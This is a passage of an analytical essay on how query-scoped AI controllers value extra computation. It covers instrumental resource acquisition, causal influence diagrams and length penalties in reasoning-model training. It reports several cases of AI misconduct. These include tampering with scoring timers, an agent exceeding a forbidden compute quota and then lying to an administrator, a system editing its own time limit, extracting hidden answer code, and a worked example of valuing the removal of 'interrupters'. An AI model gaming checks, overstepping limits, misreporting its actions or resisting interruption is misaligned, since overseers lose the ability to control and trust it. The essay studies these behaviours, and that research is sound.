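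Damani and colleagues describe a version of their method that fixes its allocation rule in advance using held-out queries. They warn that this version may exceed its budget if later queries are very different. Continually retraining the rule on live traffic could help, but that traffic depends partly on the answers the system has already given.

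## When the controller can act outside its own computation

So far, we have mostly considered a controller that chooses among computations on a fixed machine. But a question-answering system may also be able to search the web, run code or start other programs. These options belong to the controller's action set, the actions it can choose. If that set includes operations on the outside world, the controller may prefer some states of the world to others because they help it produce a better answer, even if its objective is query-scoped.

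### From choosing how to think to acquiring computers

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky responds to the suggestion that an oracle wouldn't need goals by arguing that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Very few of the possible contents of a computer's memory would be a superintelligent answer, so something has to steer the system towards one. He compares this to a person who is asked the time and says "7:30" without noticing any goal, although the answer depended on having bought a watch and looked at it. He expects a system with the goal of answering questions to choose strategies, acquire information, and also adopt the subgoal of improving its own code.

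A system can choose a strategy without affecting anything outside the machine. But if it improves its code to get better answers, acquiring more hardware would serve the same purpose. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls Marvin Minsky telling him around 1990 that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers.

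*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a passage of *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom describes how a tool might come to plan actions outside its own computation. A programmer specifies what counts as a solution, and the software searches for one. If its methods are sophisticated enough, it starts by planning the search, including which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. The plan must meet an internal criterion, such as a high enough probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. Bostrom warns that the plan may begin with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating "potential interrupters (such as human beings)", since both steps would make the software more likely to finish the search.

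Bostrom's criterion requires only a high enough probability, but the software might still never stop acquiring resources. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be certain that it has met this goal, so it keeps using resources to compute whether it has. However, this depends on how much certainty the objective requires. An AI that only has to be 99 percent sure can stop when it reaches that level, while one that maximizes its probability of success can always gain by checking again. Even the second AI would eventually stop if its objective subtracted a fixed amount for each check, as in Hay and colleagues' Theorem 5.

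The argument that a query-scoped controller would acquire resources needs four premises:

- Its objective rises if it has more computing power or is less likely to be interrupted.
- Its action set includes operations that can bring this about.
- It can predict the effects of these operations well enough to choose them for that reason.
- Its objective doesn't charge enough for their side effects to outweigh the gain.

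None of these requires a final preference about the world, so the resulting preference for computing power would be purely instrumental.

Bostrom's warning is a special case of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this idea by giving an expected-utility maximizer a random utility function that doesn't favor any outcome in advance. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not predict much. Without information about an agent's goals, one often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, a route planner might have a choice between a faster processor and access to more traffic cameras, and neither includes what the other offers. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive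 for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

His difficulty is largely that the agent's goals are unknown. For a metalevel controller, we know the form of the objective and can calculate what more computing power would be worth.

### What the standard theory leaves out

In Callaway and colleagues' decision process, the controller can only run a computation or stop. Computations "have no external effects", so running one only changes the controller's beliefs and incurs a penalty.

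The problem definition also limits the number of operations in the process, and the controller cannot change this limit. In the stock-price prediction problem, for example, the limit is 30 and the last operation must be to stop, so the controller can run at most 29 computations.

The premise about the action set therefore does not hold in the standard formalism. A controller might do better with a higher limit, but none of its actions can raise it, so the formalism is a poor guide to what a controller would do if it could rent a server.

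A system can manage its own thinking without having access to the world, and *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) treats these as separate capabilities. One system might break a goal into parts, generate its own queries, revise its plan and decide when to stop, without access to an environment. Another might have simple internal control but access to files, databases or the web. Yudkowsky's observation that an oracle must decide how to think shows only that it manages its own thinking, while Bostrom's plan also requires access to the world. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* notes, however, that many deployed systems have both capabilities.

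### What extra computation is worth

Suppose the controller could change its own limit on simulated trials. In the two-option problem, let each simulated trial of option B carry a penalty of c = 0.001, and let the operator allow only one. The choice is then worth 0.583, or 0.582 after subtracting the penalty.

With a limit of three trials, the choice is worth 0.600, or 0.597 after deducting for the trials. The program can raise this to almost 0.598 by skipping the third trial if the first two agree. Raising the limit from one trial to three is therefore worth about 0.015, and the program would give up at most that much utility to do it.

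For any odd number of trials n, the benefit over choosing immediately is

(n + 1) / (8(n + 2))

The benefit from trials is 0.083 for one trial and 0.1 for three, and it approaches 0.125, the value of knowing B's success rate exactly. After n trials, the remaining benefit is 1/(8(n + 2)), which is about 0.042 for a single trial. With unlimited computation and no penalty for using it, the program would also avoid the 0.001 now deducted for its one trial. More computing power is therefore worth at most about 0.043 to the program.

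The incentive also shrinks quickly as the limit rises. If the operator already allows 99 trials, raising the limit further can add at most 0.0012. So a controller with ample computing power for its question has little reason to acquire more.

The program can't do worse with a higher limit, since it can still stop after one trial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this in general terms. If Π₁ is the set of policies available under the old limit, and Π₂ contains all of these and possibly others, then

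sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where V(π) is the expected value of policy π and sup is the upper limit of what the policies in a set can achieve. But this holds only if the new options are free and the old ones keep their value. The paper points out that acquiring resources in practice takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response. For example, the operator might notice that the program has lifted its limit and shut it down before it answers. If a missing answer is worth zero and the chance of this is above roughly 2.5 percent, the program does better to leave the limit alone.

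Higher stakes or a longer horizon make the incentive stronger. If a success is worth a million instead of 1, unlimited computation is worth about 42,000 to the program. If the program's score is the sum over 1,000 queries like this one, and the limit would otherwise stay at three for all of them, lifting the limit is worth about 15.

We can value removing an interrupter in the same way. Suppose the limit is three, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone switches the program off before it runs any trials. If a missing answer is worth zero, preventing this is worth about 0.006. But if the interruption only makes the program answer immediately, the program still gets 0.5, and preventing the interruption is worth about 0.001. The incentive to remove interrupters therefore depends heavily on how the objective scores an unfinished job.

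The ceiling of 0.043 applies only to computation, which can improve the program's choice but can't change how good the options are. If the program could act on the world to make B certain to succeed, its score would rise from 0.582 to 1. That gain of 0.418 is almost ten times what unlimited computation could provide. A criterion fixed before the query would remove the incentive to change the options, for example by scoring the program on whether it named the option that had the higher success rate when the user asked.

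### Harm that costs the controller nothing

The ceiling limits how much of its own utility the controller would give up, but not how much anyone else might lose. Suppose the program can lift its limit only by canceling another user's job, which is worth 10 to that user. Canceling takes one operation, which reduces the program's utility by 0.001. The program gains about 0.014 from canceling the job, so it cancels it. It would do the same if the job were worth ten million, because its objective covers only the first user's answer.

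A small penalty would prevent this. If the objective counted the other user's loss at 0.2 percent of its value, canceling the job would reduce the objective by another 0.02, which is more than the program gains. However, someone has to anticipate the harm and include it in the objective.

A controller that can act on the world and is scored on only one query can also harm the user who submitted that query, because it has no reason to preserve its ability to answer later ones. A commenter on the online essay *Tools want to become agents* imagines a machine with two modules, each of which solves a different type of problem. The user wants a problem of the first type solved as cheaply as possible. The machine sells the second module on eBay and uses the money to reduce the total cost, even though the user may need that module tomorrow.

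### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for working out which parts of the world a system has a reason to control. The method uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what directly affects what and never form a loop. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for what it tries to maximize, and structure nodes for everything else. No arrows lead out of a utility node.

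Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can influence its utility through X. To check for this, we can imagine that the system makes the same decision, but X takes the value it would have had under a different decision. If the utility can then differ from its actual value, the system has the incentive. One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and also by changing the user's opinions. To check for an incentive on those opinions, we can ask how often the user would click on the same posts if other posts had already changed the user's opinions.

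The arrows show where such an incentive is possible. There must be a path, following the direction of the arrows, from the decision D through X to the utility U:

D → … → X → … → U

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier paper on the same framework, explains why both parts of the path are necessary. The system can't influence X unless a path leads from the decision to X, and it has nothing to gain from influencing X unless a path leads from X to the utility. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the effects along it may be zero or cancel out.

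The table applies this test to the two-option program. In the first row, the program can only run trials or stop, as in the standard formalism. In the remaining rows, it can also cancel the other user's job.

| Variable | Can the program affect it? | Does it affect the program's score? | Possible control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial limit, standard formalism | No | Yes | No |
| Trial limit, if canceling is possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
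| Whether the other job runs | Yes | Yes, through the limit | Yes |
| The other user's loss | Yes | No | No |

The program thus has a reason to cancel the job but no reason either to hurt the other user or to avoid doing so.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines a related concept, the intervention incentive. A system has an intervention incentive on a variable if it could score higher by also controlling that variable, whether or not it can affect the variable now. In the standard formalism, the program has an intervention incentive on its trial limit but no instrumental control incentive. If a designer later adds an operation that raises the limit, the program could score higher by using it, even though its objective hasn't changed.

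The 2019 paper also distinguishes controlling something for information from controlling it directly. In its example, a system that promotes exercise might have an incentive to improve a fitness tracker's firmware because better step counts would help it make decisions, but its incentive to increase physical activity would come from its goal. In the two-option problem, a higher trial limit helps only by informing the final choice, so it can't be worth more than perfect information. Making B succeed would be direct control, which is why it can be worth much more.

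### Replies in defense of tools

Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts unsafe agents with tools that explore solutions to given problems, compute "using assigned resources" and finish by delivering answers. Such tools don't fit the premise that the controller can affect its own computing power. If an operator assigns the machine and the tool can't change that assignment, the tool may benefit from a larger machine but can't act to get one.

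Drexler also proposes limiting what the tool knows, which weakens the premise that it can predict the effects of acting on the world. A specific plan for the outside world requires many facts that general intelligence can't supply. Drexler compares these facts to the vocabulary of Chinese, which nobody can work out without exposure to the language. A theorem prover that had learned only mathematics would have trouble predicting the effects of renting a server. He suggests starting each task from the same saved state, so that the tool doesn't gradually learn about the world from the questions it receives.

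Drexler says that these techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because someone could combine several narrow specialists into a system with much broader abilities. He also notes that reasoning from ends to means ranges from circuit design to strategic planning, with no sharp line between them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will displace tools, though it reports that Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically. If the essay is right, commercial pressure will lead developers to expand the action set themselves, without any scheming by the controller.

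Another reply is based on transparency. A constraint solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions, such as a school timetable with no clashes. If we pause it halfway, we can predict its next steps even though we can't predict the final timetable. Those steps come from a short list written by its programmers, which doesn't include renting a server. The solver also has no model of the world that it could use to work out that a server would help. This reply is convincing for such programs but weaker for a neural network that learned how to search during training, because we may know which outputs the network can produce without being able to predict which one it will produce.

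Even if an oracle has goals, as Yudkowsky claims, it isn't dangerous unless it can act on them. A chess program that can only examine lines of play won't threaten its opponent, however strongly its objective favors winning. Similarly, an objective that rises with more computing power does no harm unless the controller can act to get more. A tool's safety therefore depends on its action set, and every useful tool can affect the world at least through its answers.

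*Tools want to become agents* considers someone who asks a planning tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A commenter objects that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop wouldn't do this. The reply is that the tool can stop after proposing a plan, and the plan may still turn it into an agent.

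A tool's plan may include giving the tool more power, which is a real risk for anyone who follows plans without checking them. But this doesn't show that the tool prefers to become an agent. If the user asks for the most effective plan, and that plan is to give the tool more power, the tool has answered correctly. The same tool would have no reason to suggest this to a driver who asked for the fastest of three roads. The essay suggests that a tool might also hide this part of its plan, depending on how its designers programmed its preferences. That would require its score to depend on whether people adopt the plan, not just on how good the plan is.

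### Where the system ends

The claim that computations have no external effects assumes a boundary between the controller and the world. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky considers a proposal to give an oracle infinite negative utility if it affects the world except through its answers. He objects that thinking is a physical process. Electrons move through the transistors, the hard drive spins, and both have tiny gravitational effects outside the machine that can grow over time. Every option would then have a utility of minus infinity, so the oracle would have no basis for choosing among them. A commenter adds that programmers could make the much larger hard drives of earlier decades inch across the floor.

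The assumption of no external effects is therefore literally false for every computer. This matters less for the resource argument than for the proposal that Yudkowsky was criticizing, because an effect gives the controller an incentive only if it affects the controller's score in a way the controller can predict. Renting a server predictably improves the answer to a route query. Heat from a processor may eventually change the weather somewhere, but this doesn't predictably improve the answer.

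For systems built on language models, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) locates the main boundary inside the software, between the trained model, which produces text, and the runtime, an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests to use tools, stores its memory and enforces permissions. In the basic design, the runtime also determines when to stop and whether to retry after a failure. The model can affect the world only through requests the runtime accepts, so developers can record those requests, restrict them or run them in isolation.

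In such a system, what the controller can do depends on the runtime as well as the model. Suppose the model outputs a request for two more trials. If the runtime has a fixed limit, the request has no effect. If the runtime rents another server whenever it receives such a request, the same text gives the model more computing power.

The boundary between the model and the runtime can also move. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on long sequences of tool use. The model can then learn when to stop, which tool to use and how to recover from errors, all of which the runtime used to control. According to the paper, this should make systems more robust but harder to oversee, because fewer of the important decisions happen where developers can see and change them.

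Developers can instead keep the boundary strict and leave all authority to act with people. The paper calls this approach bounded services and includes Drexler's 2019 work in the category. Even then, a system can influence what people do by shaping what they believe and which options they consider, and people who come to rely on its advice may stop checking it.

A strict runtime makes the premise about the action set false whatever the model has learned, as long as the runtime's restrictions hold. The paper warns, however, that models trained hard on outcomes may learn to exploit gaps in a runtime's checks. In the two-option problem, a fixed limit prevents the program from running more than one trial but doesn't change the objective. If the program found a gap in the runtime that allowed three trials, using it would therefore still be worth 0.015.

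## What reasoning models are rewarded for, and what they do

Whether a program would look for a gap in its runtime's checks depends on its objective. Hay and colleagues wrote their controller's objective themselves, so they could state it exactly. Developers of language models write only the score used in training, and the trained model's own objective, if it has one, is whatever that training produced.

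A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its thinking before it answers. After each token it can continue thinking or begin the answer, so it makes the metalevel controller's choices as well as the object-level ones.

### Correctness minus a price per token

Developers teach models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning. They start with questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes several attempts at each question, the program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write text like the high-scoring attempts and less likely to write text like the others. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. For example, if rereading its work leads to more right answers, training will make the model do it more often.

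*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the typical reward as verifiable accuracy combined with a length penalty. In its simplest form, this is

R = correct − λ × length

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, length is the number of tokens, and λ is the price of a token. The average over many attempts is

E[R] = P(correct) − λ × E[length]

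This has the same form as Hay and colleagues' Theorem 4, with tokens as the computations. The benefit term comes from the expected quality of the final choice, which here is the chance of a correct answer, and the time cost is λ × length.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time without reasoning, 60 percent after 500 tokens, 75 percent after 1,500 and 80 percent after 3,000. If λ is 0.0001, the average rewards are 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50, so the model scores best by stopping at 1,500 tokens. It scores best by answering immediately if λ is 0.0005, and by using all 3,000 tokens if λ is zero.

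The benefit term follows the criterion reading because the program compares the answer with a fixed reference. This comparison also removes the problem of biased estimates, since a model earns no extra reward just for becoming more confident as it reasons.

Some rewards include no penalty for time. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, reports that the model's original reward was a score for correctness plus a score for using the required format. A model trained this way has its maximum length as what Tuisov calls a fixed budget.

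*StartLux-Decision* (October 2026) compares several settings of a training penalty that applies only beyond a set number of tokens. Without the penalty, a four-billion-parameter model reached 61.7 percent on the paper's measure of accuracy over pairs of decisions. However, its reasoning was 40 percent longer, and about a third of its attempts hit the 4,096-token limit without finishing, compared with about a tenth when the penalty began at 3,072 tokens. Starting the penalty at 512 tokens roughly halved reasoning length but reduced accuracy to 52.9 percent.

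### An early reward based on the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took their reward directly from Russell and Wefald's theory. If x is the question, y the correct answer and z the model's written reasoning, the reward is

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ log l(z)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, with or without the reasoning, l(z) is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and γ is 0.1. The first two terms are the benefit, and the last is the cost.

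Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9. The benefit is 0.59 and the penalty for the tokens is 0.46, so the reasoning is worth writing. If the same 100 tokens instead raised the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the benefit would be only 0.05 and the reward would be negative.

Because the length penalty is logarithmic, each token adds less to it than the one before. The second hundred tokens add 0.07, but a hundred tokens after the first thousand add only 0.01. A user waits about as long for either hundred, so the penalty is a poor model of delay. De Sabbata and colleagues found that a penalty proportional to length also worked, but that the logarithmic one balanced the two sides of the reward better when lengths varied a lot.

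In their training method, Expert Iteration, the model writes four chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers score the chains that lead to the correct answer and keep the best. If no chain succeeds, the model is given the answer and writes a new chain that leads to it. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the chains they kept and use the improved model to write the next set. Since the four chains are compared only with each other, the term log π(y | x) is the same for all of them and doesn't affect which one is kept. The selection therefore doesn't reward a model for getting worse at answering without reasoning.

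They tested three small models on science questions, common sense, school mathematics and logical deduction. They mainly compared their method with STaR, a similar method that selects chains only for correctness. Their method was about as accurate as STaR, slightly more so for all three models, and used 20 to 27 percent fewer tokens.

A model could achieve this by shortening everything equally, so they also compared easy questions with hard ones. They counted a question as easy if one of the models could answer it without reasoning. After STaR training, the Mistral model used 98 tokens on an easy question and 149 on a hard one. With the metareasoning reward, it used 32 and 125. Most of the reduction came from easy questions, as it should under the theory. On a broader test that included subjects outside the training data, the three models used 29 to 55 percent fewer tokens with the metareasoning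 reward than with STaR, and their accuracy changed by −1.8 to +0.2 percentage points.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) takes these results as evidence that training on the value of computation can make a model adapt its effort to the problem, though the method only makes better use of reasoning abilities the model already has. The tests involved only text generation, but De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that for agents, the penalty for computation could include the number of calls to external tools.

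### Later versions of the length penalty

A fixed penalty per token can train a model to give short wrong answers to hard questions. Many training methods score each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.0001 per token and a model makes four attempts of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, all of them wrong. Their scores are −0.05, −0.10, −0.20 and −0.30, so training favors the shortest attempt, even if the model could have solved the question with 5,000 tokens.

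*Learning When to Stop* (2025) tries to prevent this in models that reason in internal numerical states instead of text. It bases the penalty on how an attempt's length compares with that of other correct attempts, and centers the penalties on zero so that only better accuracy can raise the group's total. The models still gave up some accuracy for brevity, so the paper also adds a reward for longer reasoning on difficult questions.

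The paper calls this exchange of accuracy for brevity "reward hacking". In Russell and Wefald's theory, however, a controller should give up some accuracy if saving time is valuable enough. The label "reward hacking" makes sense if λ was meant only to discourage pointless text, not to measure how much a token actually burdens anyone.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) discounts the reward for a correct answer instead of subtracting a fixed amount per token. A correct answer after n tokens is worth γⁿ, where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.9999, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens is worth 0.905, close to the 0.9 it would be worth after subtracting 0.0001 per token. But a wrong answer is worth zero at any length, so the four failures above would score equally and training would not favor giving up early. Ayoub and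 colleagues report that their method shortened reasoning and preserved accuracy.

*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the model solves each question during training, and penalizes each token more on questions the model usually solves. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this halved the number of tokens without a significant loss of performance. It also gave better accuracy on the hardest problems than a uniform penalty.

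This token penalty doesn't represent delay either, since a user waits just as long for a token on an easy question as on a hard one. Even with a fixed penalty, a controller would use more tokens on hard questions wherever they helped. Lowering the penalty for hard questions probably helps because a fixed one discourages long attempts before the model has learned to make use of them. But questions that the model can never solve then get the lowest penalty of all, whereas Wan and colleagues' "rational abandonment" would give them no tokens.

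*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys many other variants, including one that always ranks a shorter correct answer above a longer one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) has a different aim, which is to let users choose how long the model thinks. Its prompt states a target length, and the reward is

R = task reward − α × |target length − actual length|

Suppose α is 0.0001, the target is 4,000 tokens, and the model finds the right answer after 1,000. It scores 0.7 if it stops there and 1 if it writes another 3,000 tokens, even if those tokens don't affect the answer. Because the requested length is part of the task, computation has value apart from the decision it informs, which Russell and Wefald's derivation rules out.

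*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes a model trained with a similar length term on arithmetic puzzles. The model sometimes checked in its written reasoning whether it was still within its budget, so training on length can make a model keep track of the resource it is penalized for using.

### Pricing tool calls

A penalty on tokens may have little effect on a model that can search the web or run programs, because the model can leave the heavy computation to a tool. *LightSearcher* (2025) reports that models trained for accuracy with search tools tend to search too often. Its reward penalizes extra searches only on questions that the model could answer correctly from its own knowledge. The method records the fewest searches that have produced a good answer to each question, then reduces the reward of later attempts for each search beyond that number.

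*ToolOrchestra* (2025) prices more of what a tool uses. It trains a model to coordinate other models and tools, and its reward has separate parts for solving the task, the money spent and the time elapsed on a clock:

- outcome: 1 if the attempt solves the task, 0 otherwise
- compute: −(monetary cost of the attempt)
- latency: −(clock time of the attempt)

The user sets a weight for each part and for each tool. A user who gives the outcome a weight of 1 and the monetary cost a weight of 0 asks for accuracy regardless of expense. This follows Horvitz's suggestion that the person affected by a delay should state how bad it is.

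Models trained on such rewards can learn to allocate calls fairly sensibly. In *E³-Orch* (2026), a coordinating model chooses between a cheaper, weaker assistant and a stronger one. During training, the cheaper assistant's share of calls rose from 59 to 75 percent on a set of math problems but fell from 55 to 32 percent on the ALFWorld tasks. The coordinator also finished in about 27 steps, compared with 36 for a model trained by a standard method.

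But a tool call can have effects that money and time don't measure. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's comparison of benefit and cost to agents that operate software through graphical interfaces, and points out that a tool may carry out actions as well as return information. A call that cancels another user's job may take a second and cost almost nothing, so it would barely change ToolOrchestra's reward.

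Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want a stricter rule, under which an agent calls an external tool only if it can't complete the task reliably by its own reasoning. They argue that unnecessary calls keep the agent from improving that reasoning. Russell and Wefald's theory would allow the call whenever it uses fewer resources than reasoning, for example when a calculator replaces 2,000 tokens of long division. A reward based on Wang and colleagues' argument would also value a computation for what the agent learns from it, beyond its use in the current query.

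### How far each reward reaches

Reinforcement learning adds up reward over an episode, which for these models is usually one attempt at one question or task.

| Reward | What earns reward | What lowers it | Scored over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, original reward | Correct answer, right format | Nothing | One answer |
| De Sabbata and colleagues | Higher probability of the known answer | Logarithm of tokens | One answer |
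| Xiang and colleagues | Correct answer | Tokens, at a price that depends on the solve rate | One answer |
| *INTELLECT-2* | Success on the task | Distance from the requested length | One answer |
| *LightSearcher* | Accurate answer | Searches above the recorded minimum | One answer |
| *ToolOrchestra* | Solving the task | Money and clock time | One task with many tool calls |

As written, all of these rewards are close to query-scoped. None of them adds up scores over future queries, so none gives a model a direct reason to prefer easier questions or more users.

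Two of these methods connect separate attempts. With Xiang and colleagues' method, a model that solved a question less often would be penalized less per token on it. With LightSearcher, a model that never found a way to answer with few searches would keep a lenient baseline for later attempts. In principle, a model could gain by doing worse now. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, however, ordinary training almost never led programs to follow such incentives.

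ToolOrchestra's reward also depends on measurements of the outside world. If a tool's price falls during a run, the same calls and answer get a higher score. If a model could alter the clock, it could raise its score without finishing sooner.

Training adds up reward only within an episode, but this doesn't limit what the model does during the episode. An agent may spend hours on one software task and take hundreds of actions, any of which can affect other people.

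### The score in training and the model it produces

Scoring a model on one answer at a time doesn't guarantee that its objective will be limited to that answer. Software outside the model computes the reward and uses it to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. After training, the model runs on those weights whether or not its answers are scored.

Many different policies can earn the same reward in training but behave differently when circumstances change. A model trained with a penalty of 0.0001 per token might have learned to weigh the chance of an error against the penalty. It might instead have learned to write about 500 tokens for algebra and 2,000 for geometry, or to stop when its text looks like a finished proof. Even if these policies do equally well on the training questions, they can differ when a user says that one question is worth ten times as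 much as another. Only the first policy gives a reason to spend more tokens on the more valuable question.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) concludes that reasoning models fail to ration computation across questions, and *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding that they respond only weakly to point values when they divide a shared token budget. These findings fit learned habits about how long to reason better than they fit an explicit calculation of the value of computation. The effect of a reward also depends on the starting model. In *StartLux-Decision*, the largest model already wrote short reasoning and finished reliably before reinforcement learning, which made no statistically clear difference.

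A model can also score well without learning what its developer wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an image model trained to detect pneumonia. Its training score counted correct diagnoses, and it learned to predict them by recognizing scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. This worked on familiar data, but the model did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

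Habits can also spread beyond the setting that rewarded them. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to give the system a "Nerdy" personality had the unintended effect of scoring outputs higher if they mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used outputs from the trained models to train others, and these later models also mentioned the creatures, even though the original reward no longer applied.

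Training could also teach a model to aim for the score itself. A model that can work out how it will be scored has a strategy for every task, whereas habits work only on familiar ones. Rogero reports a test of this by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception in AI systems. The researchers fine-tuned the reasoning model o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then tested it on cases where human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favored the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

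A model that pursues its score prefers a higher recorded score for the same answer, so its preference is world-directed even if the reward looks query-scoped. If the model can reach the scoring program, it has a reason to alter that program.

### Altered timers and extended limits

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, tested early versions of o3. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, METR detected attempts at reward hacking in about 1 percent of all runs, though the rate varied considerably by task. In one task, the agent has to make an operation on a graphics processor run faster, and a scoring function times the result. o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. For example, it replaced the calls to the timer so that they recorded a minimal running time, which gave an implausibly high score.

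Telling the model not to cheat had little effect. Rogero reproduces METR's rates of reward hacking under several prompts:

| Addition to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table doesn't include sample sizes, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. But no instruction came close to stopping the behavior. These rates are far above the 1 percent across all of o3's attempts, which shows that the rate depends heavily on the task.

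The system card also describes a test by Apollo Research that closely resembles the problem of a controller with a fixed trial limit. An agent had 100 compute credits, too few for an urgent training job, and was told not to change the quota. It raised a subagent's quota to 500 and ran the job. When a system administrator asked, it falsely said it had stayed within the original limit. Raising the quota is the kind of step that Bostrom's argument about acquiring computing resources predicts. However, Apollo gives the model a goal in these tests and strongly nudges it to follow that goal, so the case shows what o3 can do under pressure but doesn't show how often it would do so otherwise.

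In an older case from 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, which used existing language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried, without any such nudge, to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The system could edit the code that set the limit, so changing the limit was in its action set.

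In more recent models, cheating is hard to separate from ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used disallowed strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

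| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. METR also warns that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, but says it changed no conclusions as a result.

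Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

### Score-seeking, habit or confusion

The least worrying explanation for these cases is that the model misunderstands the task. An agent told to minimize a recorded time might think that any way of lowering the number is allowed. Rogero cites a benchmark study in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Its author says that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

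Clearer instructions in METR's prompts mostly didn't reduce the cheating, which suggests that confusion wasn't the main cause. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the systems know that the cheating goes against the user's intentions "and cheat anyway". The prompt results alone can't establish this, because a model may describe a rule correctly when asked and still fail to apply it while it works. But together with the models' written reasoning, which sometimes includes discussion of how to fool a test, these results make simple confusion an unlikely explanation for most of the o3 cases.

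A small replication bears on the choice between the remaining explanations. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, o3 reward hacked in all ten runs of a task from METR's tests. Stating more clearly that the model had to train a network and couldn't copy a reference one made no difference. Adding a warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the hacking to three runs in ten. If the warning had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

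Score-seeking explains this pattern well, because the clearer instructions did not change the expected score for cheating, while the threat of disqualification lowered it. Still, the warning may have worked because it sounded like exam rules, which a model could have learned to obey from human writing without estimating any score. The project also relied on another language model to judge which runs were hacks, and its author calls the remedy brittle.

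Imitation best explains why the AI Scientist raised its time limit. Programmers often do this when a job fails to finish, and the underlying models were trained on a great deal of code by people who did. Other companies had trained those models for general use, so they cannot have learned the behavior from rewards for completing Sakana's experiments. Imitation is a weaker explanation for the altered timer, because few programmers fake their own measurements, but a training process that rewards high scores would reinforce faking them.

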